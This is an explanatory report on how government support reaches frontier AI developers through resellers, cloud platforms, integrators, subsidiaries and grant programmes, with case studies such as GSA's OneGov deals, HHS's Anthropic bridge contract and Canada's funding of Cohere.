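# Public money that reaches AI developers through intermediaries: how it is structured, tracked and restricted

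## The kinds of public support and the parties in the chain

Governments support companies that build artificial intelligence by buying AI services for their own staff, paying for research, lending money, taking shares, forgoing taxes and providing land or time on public computers. Some of this support reaches frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It often arrives through an intermediary, meaning any organisation that receives the support first and passes some of its value to a developer. The intermediary may be a software reseller, a cloud provider, a defence contractor, a university or a company that the developer owns.

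*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 1,743 new US federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence. Agencies had legally committed $7.2 billion under these contracts and could spend up to $91.8 billion, almost 99% of it at the Department of Defense. Large established vendors dominate the total. The count depends on the wording of contract descriptions, so it may miss general cloud contracts through which agencies use AI models.

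Public spending data can miss much of the government's use of a developer's AI, as Anthropic's case shows. Its Claude models have reportedly been used across the Defense Department and the national security agencies for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning. Yet USAspending.gov, the public database, listed only one government contract with Anthropic, a State Department award of $18,960, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The Defense Department had also made the company a separate award of up to $200 million. Other companies holding the contracts probably explains part of the gap. In November 2024, Anthropic had partnered with the data-analysis company Palantir and with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to bring Claude into secure government environments, according to R&D World.

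### Forms of support

US federal law separates purchases from grants by their main purpose. Under the U.S. Code's chapter *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency must use a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's "direct benefit or use". It must use a grant when it mainly wants to transfer "a thing of value" to someone who will carry out a public purpose authorised by law, such as research. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work. An agency may also decide that a procurement contract suits a particular case that is not a purchase of this kind, so a document labelled "contract" does not prove that the government bought something for its own use.

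The other transaction agreement is a US instrument that falls outside these categories. The defence title of the U.S. Code (2021) describes such agreements as "transactions (other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants)". The Defense Department can use them to obtain research, prototypes and the production of prototypes that have succeeded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they are exempt from many of the rules on soliciting bids, publishing notices, competition and pricing, which makes them quicker to arrange and easier for companies that do not normally sell to the military. Rules on procurement ethics and national security still apply. OpenAI's first large Pentagon award, in June 2025, was an other transaction agreement worth up to $200 million, though the department committed just under $2 million at the start, as Breaking Defense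 (2025) reported.

The government gets a loan back with interest. It usually pays nothing on a loan guarantee unless the borrower defaults, and it may collect a fee for carrying that risk. The company borrows more cheaply because the guarantee reduces its lender's risk. The U.S. Code chapter's definition of a grant agreement excludes agreements that provide only a loan, a guarantee, insurance or a subsidy, so a rule that uses this definition does not cover a company whose only public support is a cheap loan.

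An equity stake gives the government part-ownership of the company, with a share of any profits or rise in value and sometimes a vote. With tax relief, the government makes no payment but gives up revenue it would otherwise have collected, and gets whatever investment or employment the relief brings about. Support in kind is something other than money, such as land, data or hours on a public supercomputer, and the government may get rent, research results or a promise to build in return. Such support can legally be a grant. When Congress reorganised the U.S. Code chapter in 1982, the drafters dropped the words "money, property, services" because, according to their notes, "a thing of value" already included them.

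### Paying a price and conferring an advantage

Public support gives a company an advantage when the company receives something the market would not have given it. If a state lends a company $100 million at 3% interest when a bank would have charged 8%, the advantage is the interest the company saves, about $5 million a year. The same loan at 8% gives no advantage. Nor does buying a service at the market price, because the government receives something of equal worth. But a purchase can hide an advantage if the government overpays. An agency that pays $10 million for a service that other customers buy for $6 million has given the seller $4 million above the market price.

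The distinction between purchases and subsidies matters because different law applies to each. Procurement law governs how an agency chooses a supplier and which terms the supplier must accept. Subsidy law governs advantages that public bodies give to businesses, and its main examples are the European Union's state aid rules, the United Kingdom's subsidy control regime and the World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies. A purchase at a genuine market price generally raises no problem under subsidy law, however large it is. A contract claim starts with the parties that signed the contract, while a subsidy inquiry starts with whoever benefited, which may be a company that signed nothing.

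Some recent American deals don't fit either picture well, because the price is close to zero. In November 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, listed Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency and xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency on its *Buy SI* page. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to use for AI in most official communications. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the order did not change the legal definition for the time being.) At such prices the developer is giving the government something in the hope of winning users and later sales, and the value of that prospect does not appear on an invoice.

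The pattern is already shifting. OpenAI's newer agreement gives agencies 50% off charges for tokens, the small units of text by which developers bill, and Anthropic's gives 40% off, so agencies' payments grow with use. This makes the deals look much more like ordinary purchases than like gifts from either side. A discount does not show that the price is at or below the market, however, since the seller sets the list price.

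### Who stands between the agency and the developer

Suppose a US agency wants its staff to use Claude and already buys its cloud services through a reseller, a company that holds a government contract and sells other companies' products under it. The agency places an order with the reseller, which buys the capacity from a cloud provider. The cloud provider owns the data centres and runs the model in a part of its network set aside for government work. It measures how much the agency uses and pays the developer its share under a private agreement. The chain has four parties and three contracts, and the government has signed only the contract with the reseller.

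The reseller is the prime contractor because it signed with the government. It is also the recipient, the organisation the government legally pays. The developer is a beneficiary, meaning that it gains economically from the public money without being its legal recipient. The reseller and the cloud provider keep a share for their own work, so the developer receives less than the agency pays. Even the buyer may not know how much less. Washington Technology's *GSA's agenda for resellers focuses on service pricing transparency* (2026) reports that Laura Stanton, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, said in August 2026 that it was "just very challenging" to tell products and services apart when one price covers everything.

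Real chains can be shorter than this one. The Federal Communications Commission paid the reseller Carahsoft $1 for access to Claude for Government, Anthropic's product for public agencies, from 6 July to 30 September 2026, according to OrangeSlices' *FCC Inks Three-Month $1 Pilot for Anthropic Claude for Government*. Anthropic also sells directly to some government customers. GSA announced that under its agreement with OpenAI, which it expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, agencies can order from OpenAI, from a reseller or through a cloud provider's marketplace. Two offices using the same model for the same work may therefore have contracts with different companies.

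The chain is longer when an integrator builds a developer's model into a larger system, as Palantir does with Claude, and sells that system to the government. According to GSA's *OneGov IT* page, an agency may authorise its integrator to place orders under OneGov, the programme in which GSA negotiates prices for the entire federal government. The integrator, a private company, then buys at the government's discount.

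Developers sometimes receive public money through a subsidiary. Press reports said the June 2025 Pentagon award went to OpenAI, but the Defense Department's notice, as reproduced by the federal contract tracker HigherGov, named OpenAI Public Sector LLC as the recipient. A subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, so the promises in an agreement it signs bind only the subsidiary unless the agreement or some other rule extends them further.

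A university that wins a research grant and awards part of it to another organisation is called a pass-through entity. If the second organisation carries out part of the funded programme, it is a subrecipient and must follow the grant's rules. A company that only sells the university computing time for the project is normally an ordinary supplier, and most of those rules do not apply to it.

One company may fill several places in the chain. In June 2026 GSA proposed a contract clause on large language models that sorts companies into four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out. A developer designs or trains the model or makes it available, an operator hosts and runs it, an integrator adapts it to a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product to the government. Google could fill all four roles because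 it trains Gemini, runs its own cloud and sells a government version of Gemini. Anthropic usually depends on another company's data centres.

### Why agencies use intermediaries

Most of these arrangements exist for innocent reasons, most obviously speed. GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is a set of long-term contracts with prices and terms already agreed. Agencies bought more than $52.5 billion of goods and services through it in the 2025 fiscal year, by GSA's figures. When GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its approved vendors in August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) noted that agencies would otherwise spend months negotiating their own terms. A reseller that already has a Schedule contract can offer a new product without the agency having to start again. In November 2026, GSA's buying page still directed agencies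 to a reseller for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok.

Security accreditation also favours buying models through cloud providers. GSA tells buyers that every cloud provider must have, or be in the process of getting, authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. FedRAMP certifies services, not models, as Anthropic explains to its public-sector customers, so a model has to run inside a certified service. Anthropic now has an authorised product of its own, but for secret material it directs customers to a restricted region of AWS's cloud. AWS advertises that agencies can use several developers' models through its government cloud with "no additional procurement or vendor onboarding", which is a strong argument for officials with deadlines.

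According to Stanton, resellers also design systems, manage licences, and handle security and compliance. GSA wants to deal more directly with the companies that make the products, and describes its use of resellers for early OneGov offers as transitional. But Stanton expects resellers to remain part of the system, and the September agreement with OpenAI kept them as one of its ordering routes.

### Why the chain causes trouble

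Rules usually bind whoever signs the agreement. Privity is the direct contractual relation that lets one party enforce terms against another. Subcontractors are companies that perform part of a government contract under an agreement with the prime contractor or with another subcontractor. An agency has privity with its prime contractor, and the prime contractor has privity with its subcontractors, but the agency has no privity with the subcontractors. As a result, a subcontractor whom the prime contractor fails to pay generally cannot sue the government for the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Protections for Subcontractors on Federal Prime Contracts*. Likewise, an agency will generally struggle to sue a developer for breaking a promise that only the reseller made.

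The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, a term that the prime contractor must also impose on the companies below it. In federal construction, for example, a 1988 law requires the prime contractor to pay its subcontractors within seven days of being paid itself, to write similar payment terms into their contracts, and to require them to do the same with their own subcontractors. Each contract passes the duty down one level, so each company owes it only to the companies directly below it. If the prime contractor leaves out a required clause, the duty may not reach the companies below, and small subcontractors generally have no claim against the agency for the omission.

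This method is harder to apply to AI services because it is not always clear whether the developer is a subcontractor. The March 2026 draft of GSA's AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined the contractor as the entity that enters into the direct contract. The draft placed AI providers outside that contract and stated that they "may or may not be subcontractors", as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* pointed out. It still held the prime contractor responsible for their compliance. The June version gave each of the four roles its own flow-down clause.

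Contractors were still unhappy. The industry association CGP (2026) replied that most of its members only integrate or use a language model, so they cannot, for example, guarantee that it is neutral or stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing what users type. CGP has an obvious interest in lighter duties, but it is surely right about this. A reseller can sign a promise about how a model behaves, but that promise is only as strong as the reseller's own contract with the company that controls the model.

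Three questions therefore come up whenever a government tries to attach a condition to its support:

1. Who is legally the recipient? In the example above it is the reseller. A rule that applies to "recipients of federal funds" may miss the developer altogether, even if most of the money ends up there.
2. Do the conditions follow the money? They may do so through a chain of flow-down clauses, through a statute that applies whether or not the developer signed anything, or through an order that forbids agencies and their contractors to use the product.
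3. Can the parties rearrange the deal to escape them? A developer might sign through a new subsidiary, sell through a different cloud provider, or spend the public money on permitted work and its own money on the rest.

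## Purchases through resellers, cloud platforms and consortia

A US agency that wants to use a developer's model can order it from a reseller, turn it on in an existing cloud account, buy a product with the model built in, or sign a contract with the developer or one of its subsidiaries. The route determines which company the government contracts with and how much of the price reaches the developer.

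### An order placed with a reseller

The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude for $1 through Carahsoft, a reseller that holds a contract under GSA's Multiple Award Schedule and had Anthropic's products on its price list. The commission used a delivery order, which is an order under a contract whose general terms already exist. Carahsoft was to arrange the subscription, and Anthropic was to give the commission's staff access to the service. The commission owed the $1 to Carahsoft. Anything Carahsoft owed Anthropic fell under a private agreement between the two companies.

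The commission first began the pilot on 23 February 2026 and cancelled it on 11 March, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*. Anthropic became an active federal contractor again on 12 June, and the commission signed the new order less than four weeks later.

Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* page listed the $1 offer "exclusively" on Carahsoft's own Schedule contract, at one price per organisation. The offer covered only Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller models, although GSA had announced access to the company's "frontier models". Agencies that needed the larger Opus models had to buy them another way.

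Officials disagree about whom an agency should call when something goes wrong. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop (*GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*) that a general agreement negotiated by GSA could leave an agency without "the hammer" it needs to make a supplier perform. Lawrence Hale of GSA replied that agencies still work directly with manufacturers and their partners. Felipe Millon, who runs OpenAI's government sales, also said agencies deal directly with the company.

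Hale and Millon are probably right about day-to-day support, but Horton is worried about enforcement. An official can call Anthropic if Claude stops working, but the agency's claim for a refund would be against Carahsoft.

### The OneGov prices and what replaced them

GSA started OneGov in April 2025 because agencies had been negotiating separately and often paying different prices for identical products. OpenAI joined in August 2025 at $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within days and added technical help with installation. Some trade reports have since described Anthropic's offer as $1 per user, but GSA's announcement and Carahsoft's listing both list it as $1 per agency.

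FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reported that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access. If every order had cost $1, the sellers would have taken in about $120 in total, so the developers were plainly not doing this for the revenue. Birgit Smeltzer, the GSA official who gave the figures, said that prices would "eventually increase" and that some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA.

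A larger sale followed in at least one case, when the Department of Transportation chose Google Workspace, Google's office software, under a five-year contract worth $89 million. Executives at Google and Carahsoft told FedScoop that the OneGov savings had made the contract possible, though they had an interest in saying so. The contract is more for office software than for AI models, but it shows how large a sale can follow a nominal first price.

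The $1 offers ended in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's ended on 30 September, and its half-price token agreement runs for 27 months, to the end of 2028, with no minimum order or platform fee. OpenAI is also waiving its licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic's offer had already been extended once when GSA announced a 40% discount to replace it on 27 October, four days before the offer was due to expire. Google's $0.47 offer for Gemini was due to end on 15 November, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

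State governments have made similar deals. In July 2026 California agreed to terms that let its departments buy Claude at half price, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). The new OneGov agreements with both developers are also open to state, local and tribal governments.

GSA estimates that its AI agreements save about $1.4 billion on tools available to roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 per employee. The estimate is a poor guide to what agencies would otherwise have spent, because most would have bought full-price licences for only some of their staff, or for none.

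Analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester warn that token pricing will make agencies' bills hard to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. A former Defense Department official argues in FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results* that the seller earns more when prompts and answers get longer, whether or not the work improves. The official would prefer that agencies pay for results, and cites a Pentagon pilot that pays AI vendors only out of the costs they eliminate. Paying for results is reasonable for a task such as predicting when an aircraft part will fail, where someone can count the failures, but it is much harder to apply to a general chatbot that thousands of people use for different things.

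### The health department's bridge contract

The end of the $1 offer caused trouble at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had given Claude to its workforce in December 2025. In October 2026 HHS gave notice that it planned to award Anthropic a contract without competition, known as a sole-source award. Its first argument, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, was that Claude belongs to Anthropic and HHS needed to continue its existing Claude service.

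A spokesperson later said this would be a six-month "bridge contract" to keep vital AI services running after the discount expired, while the department arranged a longer-term purchase. The department plans to hold a competition and sign a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for repeat orders, with several suppliers.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the department's reasoning circular in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*. Only Anthropic can supply Claude, but the department had described ordinary chatbot work such as drafting, summarising and data analysis without explaining why only Claude could do it. The department also knew when the cheap offer would end, so it had time to prepare. To Tillipman, the notice looked like an admission that the department had come to depend on one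 supplier.

David Timm, a lawyer who handles contract disputes, also doubted the continuity argument. HHS had already switched Claude off earlier in the year because of the president's ban, and had managed without it. At that time, its Food and Drug Administration began moving a chatbot called Elsa from Claude to Gemini. A competitor could formally challenge the award by filing a protest, but Timm wondered whether OpenAI or Google would bother, since both may already be selling to the department.

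The size of the award is uncertain because HHS gave no price in its notice, but it relied on a simplified procedure for contracts below $350,000. At the $15 per user per month that OpenAI normally charges for a licence, that amount would cover about 3,900 people for six months, and HHS employs tens of thousands. Either the department meant to supply only some of its staff, or Anthropic was going to charge much less, or the simplified procedure was the wrong one.

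The critics' argument is stronger. Continuity is a good reason for a short extension, but it does not show that no other product would do. The case also weakened when GSA announced Anthropic's new terms, since agencies could then order Claude through the Schedule at a discount with no minimum purchase.

### A model on a cloud provider's platform

An agency that already runs its systems on AWS can use Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers several companies' models. AWS adds the charge for Claude to the agency's cloud bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, which has similar arrangements with Google and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

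Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both offer environments authorised at FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest level for unclassified data. Anthropic says some Claude models on Bedrock are also cleared for the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified military work (MeriTalk, *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*).

Agencies can pay different prices for the same model depending on whether they buy it directly or through a cloud provider. When GSA announced the 40% discount, Anthropic said that agencies buying directly could get the new rate immediately, but that it would be extended to purchases through cloud providers only "in the coming months".

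The cloud providers have much more at stake than their fees. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds roughly 9% of it. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services by 2036 and $114.5 billion on Google's by 2033. So when an agency pays AWS for Claude, Amazon earns a fee on the sale, probably sells some of the computing behind it, and owns part of the company that receives the rest. In its stock market prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and could favour their own models.

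### A model inside an integrator's product

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System software for targeting. Claude was one of several language models in the system when American forces reportedly carried out more than 2,000 strikes on Iran in 96 hours from late February 2026, according to Poulson. When the military buys a system like this, it pays the integrator, in this case Palantir, for the whole product. The integrator chooses which models to build in, gets access to them from the developer or a cloud provider, and pays for them as one of its own expenses.

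A reseller or cloud provider that earns a percentage makes more money when an agency uses more tokens, but an integrator with a fixed-price contract pays for each extra token out of its own profit, so it has reason to use fewer tokens or switch to a cheaper model. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, complained in July 2026 that "something has gone completely wrong" with how AI companies sell tokens. As the former defence official points out in FedScoop, Palantir stands to gain if models become interchangeable. A developer whose model is built into another company's product can lose the work without any change to the government's contract.

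Integrators also place orders on an agency's behalf. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services was the first agency to use AWS's OneGov deal. GDIT, the contractor that manages its cloud systems, moved the agency's workloads over at the discounted rate.

Contracts with intermediaries can be much larger than the ones developers sign. In June 2026 GSA chose Accenture Federal Services for an $821 million order to integrate the Pentagon's War Data Platform. That is about four times the maximum any developer could receive under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements.

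### Subsidiaries and direct awards

A developer that sells to the government without a reseller may still use a subsidiary to do so. OpenAI's June 2025 award, for example, went to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, which presumably gets the models from the rest of the group under an internal agreement. A company might choose this structure to keep security clearances, audits and federal record-keeping in one place. The structure does not change the group's income, because consolidated accounts treat a parent and its subsidiaries as a single business and leave out payments between them.

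Anthropic appears not to have used this layer. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* identifies the federal contractor as Anthropic PBC. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, names the same company as the one going public. A condition that binds Anthropic PBC therefore binds the company at the top of the group.

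Claude had been used in federal contracting through partners since 2024, but Anthropic got its first direct contract with the Defense Department only in 2025. That contract was one of four from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which awarded one to OpenAI in June and the others to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The department could pay up to $200 million under each contract, or $800 million in total.

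All four were prototype agreements, a kind of other transaction agreement. The defence title of the U.S. Code allows these only under certain conditions. The usual condition, which an AI developer can easily meet, is that a company from outside the traditional defence industry takes a significant part in the work. Another is that the private side pays at least a third of the cost.

If the department chose the participants through a competition and they complete the prototype successfully, it can give them a production contract without holding another competition. A developer that wins a modest prototype award may therefore receive a much larger order without competing again.

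### Consortia and classified networks

Agencies often make other transaction agreements through a consortium, a standing group of companies, universities and laboratories whose members compete for an agency's work in a particular field. The agency typically signs one agreement with a consortium manager, which handles the group's administration. When the agency wants a prototype, the manager sends the request to the members, who submit proposals, and the agency picks one. The manager then signs a project agreement with the winner and passes on the government's payments, usually for a fee.

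Like a reseller, a consortium manager is the organisation that the government legally pays, although it doesn't build anything. If a developer joined a consortium, two contracts would separate it from the agency, or three if it supplied a model to another member. The Pentagon made its 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic without a consortium manager.

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced an agreement with seven AI companies to use their most advanced systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not included because it was in dispute with the department over limits on the military use of Claude.

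A direct agreement of this kind may still involve an intermediary. If the developer has no data centre of its own cleared for secret material, a cloud company may host the model and charge for the computing.

### Where a $1 million order goes

Suppose an agency orders $1 million of Claude usage from a reseller, which buys it through a cloud provider. Resellers' margins on such orders are generally private, so this example uses an invented margin of 5%. The cloud provider's fee can be estimated from what Anthropic has told investors.

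In 2025 Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through cloud marketplaces and paid roughly $351 million in distribution fees, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That is about 16 cents per dollar of sales.

The fee seems to have risen sharply since then. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and 48% of it, about $7.8 billion, came through cloud partners. Its fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud providers, were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If the cloud providers received all of that, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of sales through them, and less if other partners took a share.

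| Route | Reseller keeps (5%, invented) | Cloud provider keeps | Developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Through a reseller | $50,000 | $0 | $950,000 |
| Through a reseller and a cloud provider, 16% fee | $50,000 | $152,000 | $798,000 |
| Through a reseller and a cloud provider, 35% fee | $50,000 | $332,500 | $617,500 |

The developer also has to pay to run the model. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $140,000 on a sale of this size, and most of that pays for computing. If the same cloud provider supplied the computing, it would receive around $470,000 of the agency's $1 million, including its 35% fee, and Anthropic would have about $480,000 left for everything else. These rates are averages across all of Anthropic's customers, most of them presumably private companies,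 and the terms for government sales may differ.

The developer's share is smallest when the $1 million buys an integrator's product. If the integrator spent a tenth of the price (again an invented figure) on model use bought through a cloud provider, the developer would receive between $65,000 and $84,000.

### Why the same sale looks different in two companies' accounts

A company can report revenue from a sale through a partner as gross or net, and its profit is the same either way. In the table row with the 16% fee, the cloud provider bills $950,000. A developer that reports gross revenue records the full $950,000 and lists the provider's $152,000 fee as an expense. A developer that reports net revenue records only the $798,000 it receives.

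Anthropic reports sales through partners as gross revenue, while OpenAI reports some of its partner sales net. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). A company reports gross revenue if it is the principal, meaning it controls the service before the customer gets it, and net revenue if it is the agent, meaning it only arranges for someone else to provide the service. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Mills that the difference between the two developers depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

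The difference became public in October 2026. News outlets had reported in September that OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent period's sales projected over a full year, was about $70 billion, but it turned out to be about $50 billion. OpenAI had given investors a figure that counted partner sales in full so that they could compare it with Anthropic's. Cloud sales may not explain the whole gap, because a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

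Anthropic would also report lower revenue if it subtracted the cloud providers' fees. Its 2025 revenue would fall 8%, from nearly $4.6 billion to about $4.2 billion. Subtracting $2.7 billion from its revenue for the first half of 2026 would reduce the total by about 17%.

The choice between the gross and net methods matters for any rule that depends on how much of a company's revenue comes from the government. Suppose a rule applied to developers that get more than 10% of their revenue from public bodies. A developer has $100 million of direct private sales, and agencies spend $12 million on its models through a cloud provider that keeps 35%. The gross method counts the full $12 million, so the government accounts for 10.7% of $112 million in revenue and the rule applies. The net method counts only the $7.8 million the developer receives, so the government accounts for 7.2% of $107.8 million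 and the rule does not apply.

According to Anthropic's S-1, cloud partners brought in 11% of the company's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The company also warns that government actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to a summary of the prospectus in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

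The cloud percentages cover all of Anthropic's customers, public and private, so the 48% includes both agencies that use Claude through Bedrock and private companies that buy it through their cloud accounts.

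## Grants and computing time passed on by other organisations

Agencies buy access to Claude or ChatGPT for their own staff. Governments also fund work by other organisations, such as a university's research or a small company's new product, and AI developers and cloud providers benefit when that work needs a model or a data centre. The first recipient of the funding may be a university, a nonprofit, a national laboratory, a public computing centre or another company.

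Cash is the easiest form of support to track. A research group may spend part of a grant on cloud time or model credits, and most of the grant's conditions then apply to the university but not to the seller. Computing time is harder to track, because a public supercomputing centre can give a company thousands of hours on its chips without paying the company anything. A national laboratory can also share data that a developer could not get elsewhere, or assign its own scientists to a joint project while the government still pays their salaries.

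### Canada's contribution to Cohere

In December 2024 Canada promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models for businesses and governments. According to *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (Government of Canada, 2024), the money was meant to help Cohere raise enough private capital to persuade its partners to build a multibillion-dollar data centre in Canada. The government completed the agreement in March 2025 and put the project's total cost at C$725 million (Government of Canada, 2025), so it is paying up to a third.

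The legal instrument is a contribution, a Canadian form of funding with conditions that the recipient has to meet. The public funding record is *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department. The agreement runs from March 2025 to April 2049 and is "partially conditionally repayable", so Cohere may have to repay some of the money, but the record doesn't include the repayment conditions. Its full title also mentions an "annotator workforce", the people who label and grade training data. Some of the C$725 million therefore evidently pays for people, although press reports describe the project as a purchase of computing.

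The value of the support depends on how much Cohere repays. Suppose Ottawa paid the whole C$240 million at once and Cohere repaid half of it after 15 years without interest. If Cohere would otherwise have borrowed at 8%, that repayment would be worth about C$38 million today, making the support equivalent to a cash gift of about C$202 million.

The next company in the chain is CoreWeave, a New Jersey cloud provider. It builds and operates the data centre, which is in Cambridge, Ontario, according to ISED's *Strategic Response Fund*. Cohere is the anchor tenant, a customer whose early commitment makes a new building easier to finance. CoreWeave receives Cohere's payments and can sell the remaining capacity to others. If all C$725 million went to CoreWeave, up to C$240 million of that revenue would be Canadian public money, but the real figure is lower by whatever Cohere spends on annotators.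 The funding record refers to CoreWeave only as "a Data Centre provider". Nvidia probably gains too, since CoreWeave mainly rents out Nvidia's chips.

Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere's $725M Canadian AI compute plan* that some Canadian data centre operators objected to the programme paying for an American rival's building. Cohere said it had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. A senior official said that the choice of operator was up to Cohere, and that no other Canadian AI company was large enough to justify a new data centre on its own.

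The operators were right about who would benefit. Ottawa paid for computing located in Canada but did not require a Canadian supplier, so the country gets a data centre and the operating profit goes to an American company. Canada does get Cohere's model training, which the company had not been doing there because it could not find enough computing. The official also told Hemmadi that the deal was probably a one-off and that later awards were likely to favour projects with Canadian computing suppliers, which suggests that the complaint had some effect.

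The government expected the data centre to open in 2025. ISED still described Cohere's tenancy as being in the future in a later statement, written after the fund behind the contribution had changed its name.

### What the merger changes

On 16 September 2026 Cohere signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, a German company that gave up training its own large models in 2024. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the merged company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The Logic, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Cohere's shareholders will own 90% of it. The deal still needed regulators' approval in September. At the end of October BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* described it as in its final stages.

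The recipient of the C$240 million is Cohere Inc., and the funding record gives no terms for a change of ownership. Under a newer deal, made in October 2026, the federal government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere in stages, in return for shares. Cohere promised to keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

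Having its headquarters in Canada does not oblige Cohere to do all its computing there. It has also arranged to use at least 50 megawatts of capacity from Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, starting in late 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Canada's Gulf investment ties deepen with Humain AI collaboration*). More capacity will come from the cloud arm of Schwarz Group, the German retailer leading Cohere's new funding round (Marchandon, *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*). Money is fungible, so if Ottawa pays a third of the bill in Ontario, Cohere has more of its own money to spend in Saudi Arabia or Germany.

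Some of the C$1.7 billion may also go to foreign cloud providers. Joëlle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told BetaKit that the money covers partnerships with other computing companies as well as new data centres. Cohere (2026) lists Nvidia among its returning investors, so Nvidia is investing in a company that will probably spend part of the money renting Nvidia's chips.

### The US National AI Research Resource

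In Cohere's case, public money passes through the developer to a cloud provider. Companies give computing and models to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a public programme that passes them on to researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds university research, launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. By September 2025, 14 other agencies and 28 private partners were taking part, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

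At the launch of the NAIRR Pilot, Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud and Nvidia promised $30 million in support, including $24 million in computing, according to FedScoop. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects, and up to $250,000 in model access for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered to support 10 researchers. Voltage Park, a cloud company, later gave a million hours on its AI chips, according to NSF. Microsoft also offered up to $3.5 million more in credits for subjects such as drug discovery (the health research network AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*).

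These gifts probably cost the donors less than the stated amounts. If OpenAI's serving costs are close to Anthropic's 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and it values credits at its normal prices, $1 million of credits would cost OpenAI about $150,000.

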